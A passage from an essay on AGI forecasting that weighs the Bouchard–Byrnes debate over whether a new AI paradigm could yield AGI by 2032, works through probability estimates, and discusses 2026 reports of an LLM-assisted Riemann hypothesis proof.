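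The estimate depends most on the probability that the next paradigm can lead to AGI, which is also the input with the least evidence. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs might put it at 2 percent. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that LLMs lack one fairly simple learning algorithm, and that the human brain proves such an algorithm exists, might put it at 60 percent. Bouchard and Byrnes spent most of their exchange on speed, which affects the estimate less.

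The estimate falls below 0.1 percent only when the input for whether the paradigm can lead to AGI and at least one of the other two inputs take their low values. All three low values give 0.02 percent, and all three high values give 23 percent. If each input independently has a 25 percent chance of its low value, a 50 percent chance of its central value and a 25 percent chance of its high value, the average estimate is 2.5 percent. Accounting for uncertainty in the inputs nearly doubles the estimate, because the high values raise it much more than the low values reduce it.

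The chance of AGI from LLMs adds to this, and Bouchard's 0.1 percent was meant to cover that route too. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed out that the AAAI survey result is consistent with most experts giving that route a chance of 10 percent or more. If LLMs have a 10 percent chance of ever becoming AGI, and a fifth of that chance falls within the next seven years, they add 2 percentage points, more than the 1.3 from a new paradigm.

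### Whether to give a number at all

Bouchard would probably regard this estimate as guesswork, and had said that guessing probabilities about new science was "nearly a pointless exercise". They cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery without making it. How long AGI will take depends largely on which idea is right, which nobody knows. Bouchard also worried that people take invented numbers too literally. In their view, such a number is not a measurement, though it can help convey an intuition, as when someone rates a first date seven out of ten.

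Much of this is right. The estimate above runs from 0.02 to 23 percent depending on inputs that reasonable people could choose, so 1.3 percent is not a finding. Deutsch's argument is weaker on questions of timing, since a forecaster can estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. Rodney Brooks, for example, got the date of the "next big thing" roughly right, though he expected a different idea.

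But ignorance justifies a wide range of probabilities and cannot support a very low one. As Byrnes pointed out, if nobody can know how long a new paradigm will take, nobody can know that seven years is far too short. Bouchard nearly agreed and described their reason as an intuition from watching AI progress. That is a legitimate reason, but it is hardly strong enough to support odds of a thousand to one.

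Bouchard preferred not to put a number on the conditional claim, but the number for AGI overall already limits it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has already published the idea that will lead to AGI. For the chance of AGI by 2032 to be below 0.1 percent, the chance that this idea leads to AGI by then, if it has been published, must be below 1 percent. Bouchard called the chance that the right paradigm already exists "basically unknowable". If it could be 10 percent or 50 percent, being sure of the overall figure requires being sure of the conditional claim that progress from a published idea to AGI will be very slow.

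### What has happened since

One of Bouchard's premises has not held up in 2026. In the October post, Bouchard challenged readers to get a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight out of an LLM, and said nobody had done so despite the trillions of words LLMs had produced. Bouchard repeated the point in November and doubted that even a million times more data and computation would change it. Many well-informed people had similar expectations. For example, a journalist who began reporting on AI and mathematics for Quanta that autumn expected the impact to be limited.

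By July 2026, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

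In the comments on the October post, Bouchard had written that it would count as a new idea if someone told an LLM to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs, and it succeeded. The Riemann proof does not quite fit, because an expert was involved throughout. In a statement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude to the right setting, but that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects closer examples, which LLMs discovered from generic prompts. One began when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. METR cautions that such prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problems, training the model and checking the answers. Even so, LLMs have clearly produced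 correct new ideas.

These results are evidence about the limits of LLMs, but they are hardly evidence about how quickly a different paradigm could develop. They should raise the estimated chance that LLMs themselves lead to AGI, but they do not show that LLMs meet the rest of Bouchard's definition of AGI, which includes learning from as few examples as a person needs and being as reliable as a person. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

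Byrnes's expectations have not held up perfectly either. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a simple idea could stay undiscovered for decades despite a large reward for finding it. The hypothesis was then 166 years old and was proved within 17 months, which Lindy's law would have given a 0.8 percent chance. Forecasters repeated Wilbur Wright's mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the same article as Alpöge, remarked that a week before the proof, they still expected it in 2035.

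Byrnes had also predicted that LLMs would remain a research tool, like a search engine or a programming library, and would not become autonomous researchers. They have already gone well beyond that in mathematics. If they also become good at looking for new AI paradigms, the next one could arrive sooner, even if LLMs can never become AGI themselves. Doubling the speed of the search would raise the chance of a breakthrough within seven years from 28 to 46 percent, and the estimated chance that a new paradigm leads to AGI from 1.3 to 2.2 percent.
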